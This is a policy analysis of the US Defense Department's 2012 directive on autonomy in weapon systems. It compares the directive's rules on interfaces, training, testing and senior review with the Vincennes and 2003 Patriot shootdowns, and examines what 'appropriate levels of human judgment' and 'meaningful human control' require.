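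Correspondence between the Army Research Laboratory and the Office of the Secretary of Defense before November 2012 would show whether Hawley's findings arrived in time. Any Aegis briefings the Navy gave the group would show whether officers presented the Vincennes as a warning or the system's later record as proof that supervised automation works. The easiest evidence to get is testimony from Scharre and the other members, who could say which cases the group discussed and whether anyone proposed naming them in the text.

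## Which requirements of the directive answer which failures?

Without the drafting records, the closest public evidence of the accidents' influence is how the directive's wording compares with the failures investigators found in 1988 and 2003. The rules and most of the failures are documented, but any claim that a particular rule would have prevented a particular failure is an inference. Even where a rule matches a failure, the accident may not have inspired it, because engineers follow many of the same rules for other reasons.

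The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous weapons include systems that find, track and prioritise targets but leave the choice of target to a person. The Vincennes's crew used Aegis in that way, so the directive's rules on displays, training and testing would cover a ship in the same position after 2012. The department made only administrative changes in May 2017, so these requirements stood until the 2023 revision.

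| What the 2012 text requires | Failure it would address | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures that lead to unintended engagements | All three shootdowns | Close for the F/A-18. For the airliner and the Tornado it depends on the meaning of "unintended". |
| An engagement that ends in the time operators intend, or else stops or asks them | The Patriot missile that looked for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 | Weak, because the rule concerns time |
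| Displays and controls that trained operators readily understand | Aegis altitude readouts and firing buttons | Close |
| Traceable feedback on the system's status | The airliner's changed track number; Patriot batteries left in automatic mode | Close |
| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The order to bring Patriot launchers to ready | Close |
| Certification of operators | Patriot crews who knew the drills but not the system's weaknesses | Partial, because the Army already certified crews |
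| Periodic review of training and doctrine | Patriot test findings that never reached the crews | Close |
| Realistic tests and a search for emergent behaviour | False tracks from interfering radars; a sky full of friendly aircraft | Close |
| Retesting after changes to the system | Launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode | Partial, because commanders changed a procedure and not the software |
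| Use that is consistent with testing and training | Launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode | Close |
| Anti-tamper mechanisms and information security | None | None |

### What counts as a failure

The directive's purpose clause depends on two terms, "failures" and "unintended engagements". The glossary defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects that the operators "did not intend to be the targets". The F/A-18 shootdown clearly fits this definition, since nobody meant to attack an American aircraft and the tactical director had not meant to order a launch.

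The airliner and the Tornado are harder to classify. Captain Rogers meant to destroy the aircraft on his display, and the Patriot crew meant to destroy what their computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile. Both engagements were intended if we judge by the object on the screen, but unintended if we judge by what the object really was. The glossary doesn't specify which reading applies, but the second makes more sense, because the first would put most cases of mistaken identity outside the purpose of the policy.

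The directive's glossary defines a failure as any real or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". The "or" between "intended" and "designed" matters because a system can perform as designed but not as its operator intended. In the Department of Defense's Fogarty report, Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and treated the crew's mistakes as a separate matter. A Patriot battery that fires when someone readies its launchers also performs as designed, though not as that person intended.

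Both cases can count as failures under the directive, because its list of causes includes human error and "human-machine interaction failures" alongside malfunctions, coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An investigator applying this definition could not stop at finding that the equipment had worked. But the directive does not require anyone to investigate or report a failure.

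### Stopping or asking the operator

A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

This rule might not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, though it looks like an answer to it, because it applies only when an engagement takes too long. In the shootdown, the Patriot missile's seeker found something other than the ballistic missile the computer had predicted and attacked it anyway. The missile took no longer than expected, so it could have obeyed the rule and still hit the aircraft. The rule is better suited to a weapon that searches for a long time while the battlefield changes. A rule that a weapon must stop when it finds something other than its expected target would have addressed the accident, but the directive has no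 such rule.

The directive defines a human-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. Patriot operators already had this ability. Hawley's outline of an engagement includes the operator's option to abort a missile in flight, and the Army's board faulted the tactical director for not using it. The option helps only if the operator has reason to doubt the track and enough time to abort.

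Accounts differ widely on how long the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) The British inquiry put it at about a minute. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither account reconciles them. A rule that the system must ask the operator adds very little if the operator has ten seconds, but it could help if the operator has a minute and another source of information to check.

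### Displays and controls

The directive sets three requirements for the interface between people and machines, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets.

The requirement that the interface be readily understandable to trained operators fits the problems with the Aegis displays well. Besides the marker for rising and falling aircraft, Crowe wanted vital data on the large screens, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays. The Fogarty report records that some replies to the ship's transponder queries appeared on a separate indicator and never reached the main consoles, so two displays could disagree about the same aircraft. The operator who announced an F-14 reported a military reply on that indicator, while the ship's central system held only a civil code.

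The firing controls also caused trouble. As the airliner approached, the officer coordinating air defence had to press a button naming the missile he wanted. The console repeatedly showed "SELECT WEAPON", but he pressed "ENGAGE" four times. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. Another operator had to request a guidance radar more than twenty times before the system accepted, because his superiors had not yet completed the authorisation.

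These are plainly interface failures, but correcting them would not have saved the airliner, because clearer buttons would have made the ship ready to fire sooner. The directive's requirement for understandable controls improves both speed and judgement, but only better judgement would have helped that day.

The interface must also provide "traceable feedback on system status". The directive doesn't define "traceable", but a natural reading is that an operator can follow what the system has done and why. The best example of a failure to do this is the airliner's track number, which Aegis changed without alerting the crew. According to the Fogarty report's chronology, about three minutes after the change the British warship Manchester transmitted the old number, 4474, as the label for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog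 of War*, Rogers asks about 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots.

The chronology gives some support to this version. At 06:52 someone on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, when the system recorded that aircraft at 448 knots. Two men later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although Aegis recorded it at about 380. The similar speeds suggest that the crew received information about the wrong aircraft, but they don't prove it, because the records don't show that either man had looked at 4474. An alert that the track number had changed would have been a simple form of traceable feedback.

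Status feedback also bears on the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director needed to know that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, with a target already in the computer. A display at battalion headquarters that clearly showed the mode would have helped whether he had never known this or had forgotten it. There is no public record of what his display showed, so the link between the feedback rule and his mistake is an inference.

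The remaining requirement is clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. An order to prepare Patriot's launchers activated its firing function, which is close to a textbook violation. This was partly a design problem, because Patriot's automatic mode had no setting that gave commanders a second look before each shot, so they improvised with the launchers. The directive requires clear procedures for a system's existing functions, but it doesn't require designers to split an all-or-nothing function into parts that an operator can control separately.

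### Training and doctrine

The heads of the armed services must certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures well enough to exercise appropriate human judgment. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the capabilities and limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

Certification alone would not have helped in 2003, because the Army already certified crews who had learned little beyond the drills. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The value of the directive's clause therefore depends on what certification covers. A crew certified only on procedures might know how to engage an anti-radiation missile without knowing that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for one.

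*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports another problem from an Army briefing. The officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". A one-time certificate doesn't guard against the gradual loss of skills, but periodic review might if reviewers compared the training with the airspace crews would actually work in.

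The review clause also addresses a failure of communication inside the Army. Its tests had found Patriot's classification fault, but the finding never reached the crews. Hawley explained that such findings tend to get lost because of how the Army followed up its tests. When a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator checked its progress. When a test exposed poor training, the evaluator could inform the training commands but believed he had no authority to demand a plan from them.

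The directive makes the service secretaries responsible for both hardware and training. A single list of their duties covers safeties, software checks, interfaces, certification and doctrine, and an under secretary of defense oversees training policy. This puts training closer to an equal footing with hardware. But the directive sets no interval for the periodic reviews and has no equivalent of the "get well" plan, so a service could note a problem in a review and take no further action.

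Hawley went through about twenty years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes shootdown, though specialists had discussed it widely. The directive's review clause does not require a Patriot reviewer to study an Aegis accident like that one, because it concerns the limitations of "a system's autonomy", meaning the system under review.

The Defense Science Board had asked for more than the directive requires. Hawley quotes unclassified extracts from its full report on Patriot, which recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" and a move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. The directive's references to realistic conditions cover the training advice in general terms, but it has no counterpart to the advice on putting a person back in the loop.

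### Testing against a realistic world

Systems must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, and realistic trials both during development and in operational conditions. The aim is for them to work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An adaptive adversary changes its behaviour in response to the weapon, for example by flying decoys once it learns what the radar detects. A test with a fixed script can't represent that behaviour. This clause closely matches the auditors' criticism that crews could predict the threats in the Aegis trials.

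Adversaries did little to cause the Patriot shootdowns, however. The difficulty in 2003 came from thousands of friendly flights and very few enemy missiles. The directive never mentions friendly aircraft, so a test designer would have to infer them from the phrase "realistic operational environments". The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) was more specific in its 2005 assessment of Patriot, where it wanted simulators to load a battalion with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

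Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Such behaviour arises from the interaction of parts, or of a system and its surroundings, and may not appear when engineers test each part alone. The false ballistic-missile track before the F/A-18 shootdown is a clear example. It came from interference between radars, so trials of a single battery on an empty range would probably have missed it. This requirement is one of the closest matches between the directive and the accidents, but many kinds of complex systems produce such surprises, and the drafters could have learned of them without Patriot.

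The Tornado shootdown exposes a weakness in relying on tests. Tests had already revealed that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley reports that the Army assumed operators would compensate and never checked that assumption in a trial. The directive requires systems robust enough to minimise failures and training that covers their limitations. Had these requirements been in force, they should have made the Army either fix the fault or teach operators about it. Yet the 2012 text leaves the services to judge when a system is robust enough, and they face pressure to field equipment quickly. Hawley felt that pressure in 2006, when he evaluated how soldiers performed in a trial of new Patriot software.

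The Army had written that software to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team saw the crews fall behind in training before the trial began, and during the trial mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still, in his words, "all-too-frequent". Testers rewrote events to match what the crews could do. Hawley called this a "hollow test", the Government Accountability Office's term for a test that takes place on schedule but teaches little about the system. The Army also classed soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of system performance, which made it a secondary concern.

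The directive's general testing rules don't say how well trained the crews in a trial must be. A stricter standard applies to weapons that need senior review. Before fielding one, officials must make sure that its interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to let people use it with proper judgment. Supervised defensive weapons like Patriot are exempt from that review, so the clause closest to Hawley's criticism of Patriot doesn't apply to it.

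The directive requires retesting whenever a system changes after its initial operational test. Engineers must run regression tests, which check that new software has not broken something that used to work, and must confirm that critical safety features still function. The services already did this kind of work. According to DOT&E, the Army began a trial of a later Patriot software version in May 2012, before Ashton Carter signed the directive that November, and finished it in January 2013 with "Regression Test 2". The retesting rule looks like established engineering practice that the drafters wrote into policy, so it is weak evidence that the accidents influenced them.

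### How "ready" can mean "fire"

Under the retesting rules, regression testing must identify any new "operating states" and any change in the "state transition matrix". The glossary defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and the matrix as a description of how the system can move from one state to another. Testers must then characterise how the system behaves in each new or revised state.

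This example is an illustration, not the Army's own analysis, and it leaves out most of Patriot's real settings. Suppose a battery has two engagement modes, semi-automatic and automatic, and two launcher settings, standby and ready. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 operating states. Each can change into any of the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible transitions. The table shows what happens after each transition if the computer already has a target classified as valid. Each row is the state before the change.

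| From | To semi-automatic, standby | To semi-automatic, ready | To automatic, standby | To automatic, ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, standby | – | Waits for authorisation | No launch | **Launches unless stopped** |
| Semi-automatic, ready | No launch | – | No launch | **Launches unless stopped** |
| Automatic, standby | No launch | Waits for authorisation | – | **Launches unless stopped** |
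| Automatic, ready | No launch | Waits for authorisation | No launch | – |

In semi-automatic mode, a battery ordered to bring its launchers to ready waits for a person to authorise a shot, but in automatic mode the same order causes it to fire. The wording of the order and the physical action are the same in both modes, and the order doesn't specify which mode the battery is in. The tactical director in 2003 apparently expected the system not to fire.

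A tester who filled in the matrix would see the problem only by testing with a target present. With no target in the computer, readying the launchers does nothing alarming in either mode. Adding "target held" or "no target" doubles the states to eight and raises the number of transitions to 56. Real systems have far more settings. Ten independent on/off switches give 1,024 states and over a million transitions, so engineers have to choose which ones to test. Software can search a large matrix quickly, which is one reason for the directive's preference for automated regression tools, but it can't search settings that nobody thought to include.

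Patriot's engineers already knew that automatic mode fires when a launcher becomes available, because that was how the mode worked. The matrix would have helped by showing commanders that their improvised safeguard had created a trap, and by getting that fact into training. The testing rule would therefore have done little unless the training rule had also worked.

The retesting rules apply to changes in "the system", but the commanders of 2003 changed a procedure, so a literal reader could conclude that keeping the launchers on standby required no new test. The duties of regional commanders cover the case better, because they require commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with "their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine". Under that clause, a commander who wanted to combine automatic mode with launchers on standby should have asked whether anyone had tested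 the combination or trained crews to use it. Commanders could easily have overlooked the clause in the days after a fatal accident, when they were trying to make the system safer.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that testers find no failures at all. If each trial has the same probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could plausibly be, statisticians ask which value would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

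(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a rate below about 1 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

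It is hard to show from combat data that a weapon that rarely fires has a low error rate. Even if all eleven of Patriot's engagements in 2003 had gone well, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate would still have been about 24 per cent. A system that chose the wrong target 18 per cent of the time, as Patriot did that spring, would get through eleven engagements without an error about one time in nine.

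Errors that are rare per observation are even harder to rule out by testing. If the radars observed friendly aircraft millions of times, as the Defense Science Board thought possible, even a one-in-a-million fault mattered, and ruling it out by testing alone would take about three million clean observations. Simulators can produce that many runs, but 3,000 runs of one scenario are not 3,000 independent trials, and a simulator whose designers left out interference between radars would never produce the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. The formula accounts for chance in the sample but not for errors in the simulator's model of the world. Crews can't supply enough independent trials either, because they learn the script.

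The directive sets no numerical threshold for reliability. For weapons that need senior review, the test plans must establish reliability to a standard that matches the harm an unintended engagement or loss of control could do. This flexibility is defensible, since one figure could hardly suit both a radar jammer and a missile battery near an air corridor, but it lets two officials apply the directive to the same test report and disagree about whether the weapon passed. If the directive had also required a statement of the reliability bound that the trials supported, officials would still have made the decision, but they would have known how strong the evidence was.

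### Rules without an accident, and failures without a rule

Some of the directive's requirements have nothing to do with the shootdowns. Weapons must have anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it hard to open or alter them, and information assurance, which protects their data and networks, but nobody had hacked or altered Aegis or Patriot. The 2017 update replaced the reference on information assurance with a newer instruction, "Cybersecurity".

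The directive repeatedly pairs unintended engagements with "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", so its drafters were guarding against hijacking as well as accidents. It also lists enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, though the 2003 interference came from friendly radars. The rule for unmanned weapons that lose their communications link does not correspond to any accident covered here, nor do the clauses on foreign sales and public statements.

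The failures that the directive doesn't address matter more for judging influence. The Defense Science Board's main complaint about the Patriot fratricides was the poor performance of the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft, and the second was the lack of a shared air picture. The directive addresses neither, except through its general demand for realistic testing. Identification equipment and data links belong to whole fleets of aircraft and ships, so a policy on autonomy would be an odd place to regulate them. Still, rules based on the Patriot findings alone would have been noticeably different.

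The directive also doesn't address the order in the Gulf to treat every track from Iran as a presumed enemy. It requires people to follow the applicable rules of engagement but doesn't set their content. Nor does it include Crowe's advice that a ship working among airliners should formalise how its crew designates targets, and that a senior officer should confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just before the captain fires. The general duty to establish doctrine and procedures would allow such rules but doesn't require them.

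The directive also has no clause on stress or on how long a person can watch a screen, problems that General Crist raised in 1988 and General Vane in 2004. By 2017 Hawley doubted that training could solve the problem, and called reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. He also reported that Patriot software trials still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. The directive's rules on interfaces, training and testing all assume that a well-informed operator will notice a problem in time, and Hawley's evidence casts doubt on that assumption.

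## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

The central rule of the 2012 directive requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that lets commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense repeated the phrase in the conditions for senior review and in the rule on certifying operators, but did not define it. The directive's glossary defines "operator" but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

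The design rule is met if a weapon leaves people enough room for judgment, even if a particular crew then judges badly. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The design rule names commanders as well as operators, so some of the judgment can come from an officer who is not at the console. It also applies to "the use of force", which can mean a whole mission or a single missile.

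### Why the phrase is flexible

The US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" in an August 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes. The government's reason was that different weapons, kinds of warfare and circumstances need different levels of judgment, and different functions of one weapon can too. Patriot's computer, for example, handles tracking in both automatic and semi-automatic modes, but in semi-automatic mode the crew controls the launch.

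The white paper is weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind, because it appeared six years after the directive, when the United States was arguing for the phrase in Geneva. Robert Work, who was under secretary of the Navy in 2012 and later deputy secretary of defense, gives a more practical motive in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that by 2009 weapon designers were asking the Office of the Secretary of Defense how much autonomy it would allow, and that the directive was issued in response.

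His account is the best support so far for the view that developers' uncertainty prompted the directive, though he gave it from memory nine years later. If he is right, the flexible wording makes sense, because the designers were working on everything from torpedoes to missile defences and no single amount of human involvement would have suited them all. This explanation of the drafters' reasoning is an inference.

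### Why nobody has to approve each shot

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, confirmed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it leaves out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose. He explains appropriate judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who remains accountable for it. He knows the 2023 text first-hand and the 2012 text only second-hand, but the rule on human judgment is the same in both.

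Horowitz's simplest example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it fires by itself. Horowitz finds human judgment both when a commander authorises the gun's use to protect the ship and when the operator turns on the automatic mode.

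He then considers weapons that leave people less to do. A pilot might fire a missile that uses AI to find its target, in a place where jamming prevents anyone from calling it back. Horowitz sees little difference between this missile and the radar-guided ones pilots already fire, except that its seeker is smarter. In a harder case, a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft picks out the bombers itself. The commander is still accountable for the mission. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight and a narrower mission, because ground combat involves so many different situations and targets.

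Work gives the example of an air-dropped dispenser that releases forty small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so requiring a person to approve every attack would take forty operators. In his CNAS paper, he proposes that the standard of human judgment is met if the weapon's choice of target belongs to a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

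Senior officers have nevertheless believed that the policy requires more. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who managed requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for defence against drones, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. In a CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen cited this statement and wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong". The mistake mattered because it concerned Pelini's own area of work. Defending a base against a swarm of drones is one of the uses that the directive exempts from senior review.

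Allen's other example is less clear. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that he drew the line at lethal force against another person, where a human had to be part of the decision. He added that he thought this was "well within our current policies". Allen treats this as a misreading of the policy, and the news outlet Breaking Defense reported it as official policy. But Murray may have meant only that the policy allowed him to set a stricter limit.

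Horowitz blames the confusion on people using the word "loop" for two different decisions. A commander who approves a mission is in the operational loop, while an operator who approves a shot is in the tactical one. The same ambiguity appears in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV on new US targeting doctrine. The doctrine, which the Pentagon approved that April, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The doctrine and the official's statement can both be accurate if "the loop" means the operational one, but readers who picture someone approving each shot will think the official promised more than that.

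### Meaningful human control

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the advocacy group Article 36 introduced in 2013. At a minimum, it rules out machines that apply force without any human control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who add that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense.

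Bode and Watts identify three elements of control in publications from 2020. The technological element is what designers build into the weapon, such as limits on the types of target it can attack. The conditional element is where and for how long people may use it. The decision-making element is what the people in charge understand about the weapon and whether they can switch it off.

The campaigners' phrase differs from the Pentagon's partly in which human decisions it requires. Many supporters want people to think about the target before every attack, whereas Horowitz accepts a decision to launch a mission as enough. But Bode and Watts also count the contributions of several people at different stages of targeting, and some participants in the debate use the two phrases for the same idea. The larger difference is that campaigners want a treaty banning weapons that fall short, while the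 directive bans no category of weapon in advance and leaves officials to judge each case.

The US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control". According to Horowitz, the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't have, let alone unguided bombs. Work worries that a rule requiring real-time supervision of every weapon would push commanders towards less accurate ones.

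These objections work better against a demand that someone be able to stop the weapon at every step than against the version with three elements, because the United States has long relied on the technological and conditional elements. Work himself describes how the military restricted its autonomous weapons by target type, search area and search time. He also recalls LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A campaigner could call that decision a defence of meaningful human control.

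The campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", is also imprecise. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who support it, say its "constructive ambiguity" has helped governments talk to one another, but concede that substantive work remains to determine what kind of control is meaningful.

### Judgment in Patriot's modes

The directive's glossary defines target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". In a Patriot battery's semi-automatic mode, an operator makes that determination, so the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon. In automatic mode the computer makes it, so the battery is a human-supervised autonomous weapon. Applying the directive to Patriot this way is an inference, since the department has published no such analysis.

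In semi-automatic mode, a person has to accept the computer's classification before anything launches. The commander decides beforehand which crews are on duty, what they know, and what checks they must make on a doubtful track. Even with these controls, people may exercise little judgment in practice. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide with little information. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, a requirement for approval becomes just a brief chance to object.

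Specialists disagree about how to label this mode, in which the program selects a target and waits for approval. Hawley calls it in-the-loop control. On the scale that Bode and Watts adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the operator is "on the loop", a label that Hawley keeps for the automatic mode. Their disagreement supports Horowitz's suggestion that officials should stop using the "loop" terms.

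In automatic mode against aircraft, the commander makes his main judgment before any track appears. He has to decide whether there are so few friendly and civil aircraft in the area that a computer's classification is a good enough basis for killing. During a massed raid, with friendly flights grounded or kept to known corridors, he might reasonably decide that it is. He could not reasonably have decided that over Iraq in 2003, when coalition aircraft filled the sky. The best argument for a flexible standard is that the same automatic setting can be appropriate in one situation and inappropriate in another.

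The case for automatic mode is stronger against ballistic missiles, because crews have very little time and no friendly aircraft flies like a ballistic missile. The commander no longer decides on each shot but still has to judge whether the missile threat justifies the mode, whether nearby radars might interfere with one another, and when to make launchers available.

Whether the F/A-18 shootdown met the standard depends on which human decision counts. By Horowitz's reasoning about Phalanx, people had exercised judgment, because commanders had authorised Patriot's use and someone had set the batteries to automatic. Work's test is harder to apply because the tactical director's order to ready the launchers was deliberate but was not a decision to attack. If setting the mode was the decision to attack, the engagement met the standard even though nobody intended it.

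Horowitz's requirement that the decision be informed gives a more sensible result. Whether the director never knew the batteries' mode or had forgotten it, his order was not an informed decision to use force. The directive gives this reading some support, because its rule on interfaces refers to "informed and appropriate decisions". But that rule concerns operators engaging targets, and the directive does not specify how much a commander must know when he delegates the engagement to a machine.

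### Which weapons skip senior review

The 2012 directive exempts some human-supervised weapons from senior review, on conditions that the 2023 revision adjusted. To qualify, a weapon must let operators step in and end an engagement, and it must not select people as targets. It must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It must also protect either a crewed installation from a fixed position or the crewed vehicle that carries it. Aegis defending its own ship and a Patriot battery guarding an air base against missiles both meet these conditions.

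The rule about people presumably refers to individuals, not the vehicles they travel in, because otherwise the exemption would not cover Aegis or Patriot when they fire at crewed aircraft.

The exemption depends on how a weapon is used. The directive requires regional commanders to get specific approval before using a weapon outside the exempt categories, so a battery could move in and out of the exemption without any change to its equipment. The table's verdicts are inferences from applying the 2012 text to Patriot.

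| How the battery is used | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Not needed | A person decides to engage each target |
| Automatic mode against ballistic missiles aimed at a base | Not needed | A time-critical attack on a crewed site |
| Automatic mode against a massed air raid on a base | Not needed | A saturation attack on a crewed site |
| Automatic mode against scattered aircraft, with minutes to decide | Probably needed | Neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |
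| Automatic mode in support of an advancing army | Unclear | A moving force is not obviously an "installation" |

For a weapon outside the exemptions, the three officials who conduct the senior review must make sure of five things before development:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment;
- the weapon can finish an engagement in the intended time, or else stop or ask;
- safeguards address failures and loss of control;
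- plans exist for tests that match the harm an error could do;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Six conditions apply before fielding. They cover the same subjects as the earlier requirements but call for results instead of plans, and they add that crews must have adequate training and readily understandable controls.

An exempt weapon must still meet the general rules on testing, controls, training and legal review, but the service does not have to convince three senior officials, most of whom have no stake in the programme, that it has done these things well.

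The three officials who conduct the senior review can approve a weapon outside the exempt categories, but they must apply the eleven conditions, and the general rules on design and testing still hold. A 2013 HuffPost commentary was right that they need not ask the secretary of defense, but wrong to call the review a loophole for overriding the directive's safeguards. The waiver is closer to a loophole, because it lets the deputy secretary lift the review's requirements, except legal review, when the military need is urgent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress now requires the department to notify it of any waiver.

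### Is the exemption justified?

Officials most often argue from experience. Horowitz writes that such weapons have existed for decades and that ordinary review processes are enough for them. Phalanx, for instance, has protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. CSIS notes that dozens of militaries use automated missile defences and that most governments accept them. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a treaty, regards systems such as Phalanx as less worrying. According to Bode and Watts, the campaign reasons that these systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions instead of people, and can be overridden.

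Supporters can also argue that a base under a missile salvo may have no way to respond in time except automatic fire, and that holding fire can lead to more deaths than a mistaken shot. People on the spot can also see what the system is doing and stop it, unlike a distant operator with a broken data link. The directive doesn't explain the exemption, but it limits it to crewed sites and vehicles and to sudden or massed attacks, which fits this reasoning well.

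Each argument for the exemption is weaker than it looks. Short reaction times explain why a weapon needs an automatic mode, but senior review happens long before any battle and doesn't slow the operator. Decades of experience are evidence only about designs that armies have already used, while the exemption would also cover a new system with new software if it had the same role.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the main evidence against relying on either a weapon's service record or its crew. Patriot had been in service for nineteen years and soldiers sat at its consoles, yet the people on site did not recognise the false track. The battery was supporting an advance, so it may not have met the exemption's terms exactly, but that did not cause the accident. A battery guarding an air base could have received the same false track and the same order.

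Senior review might not have caught the problem. To field Patriot, the Army would have had to show that its crews understood the limits of the system's automation, which would have been hard in 2003. But senior officials can't assess an interaction between radars that the testers never saw. There was also no record of the review being used for at least its first ten years. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the department had tried to obtain the approval, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigour. Another explanation is that many officers never applied because they thought autonomous weapons were banned.

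### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts reject the assumption that old defensive systems are safe. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems around the world and examined five shootdowns: Iran Air 655, the two Patriot cases, a Malaysian airliner in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020.

Bode and Watts call human control over air defense systems "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, operators can't deliberate, because the system is too fast and complex and they have too much to handle. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as each generation of equipment took over more of the work. Gunners in the Second World War tracked enemy aircraft by hand, even when an automatic sight corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and missiles then left less and less time to respond, and operators became supervisors of machines. Bode and Watts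 conclude that this left operators with a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex", which matches Hawley's findings on Patriot.

Their most original claim is that the routine use of air-defence systems, which they say at least 89 states have, has taught governments to regard a small human role as appropriate without ever debating it. If so, diplomats writing a rule on meaningful human control would be starting from a standard that practice has already lowered. This would be especially troublesome under the directive's wording, because "appropriate" could come to mean whatever armies usually do.

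The shootdowns show how badly supervision can fail, but Bode and Watts's claim that air defence has lowered expectations elsewhere is an inference, since they describe the norm as one that policymakers leave unstated. Because their cases are accidents, the study also can't show how often supervision succeeds. The Vincennes fits the argument poorly, because its crew decided to fire and the computer's data were right.

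Two months after the study, Work's CNAS paper in effect made the opposing case, though not as a direct reply. He argues that automation has made force more discriminate. Half of the American bombs that fell on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, whereas modern guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less. Like Scharre, he suggests that better automated processing might have saved the Iranian airliner. These are good reasons not to assume that more manual control means fewer deaths. But Work also claims that such weapons have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades, and he describes Patriot's automatic mode without mentioning the aircraft it shot down in 2003.

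An essay in War on the Rocks partly agrees with the critics but reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better ways to make weapons safe. It adds that a person in the loop can make some systems work worse, such as a ship's defences against very fast attacks. Hawley's evidence on Patriot only partly supports this argument, because it shows that poorly prepared supervisors add little but also that the automation made errors a person needed to catch.

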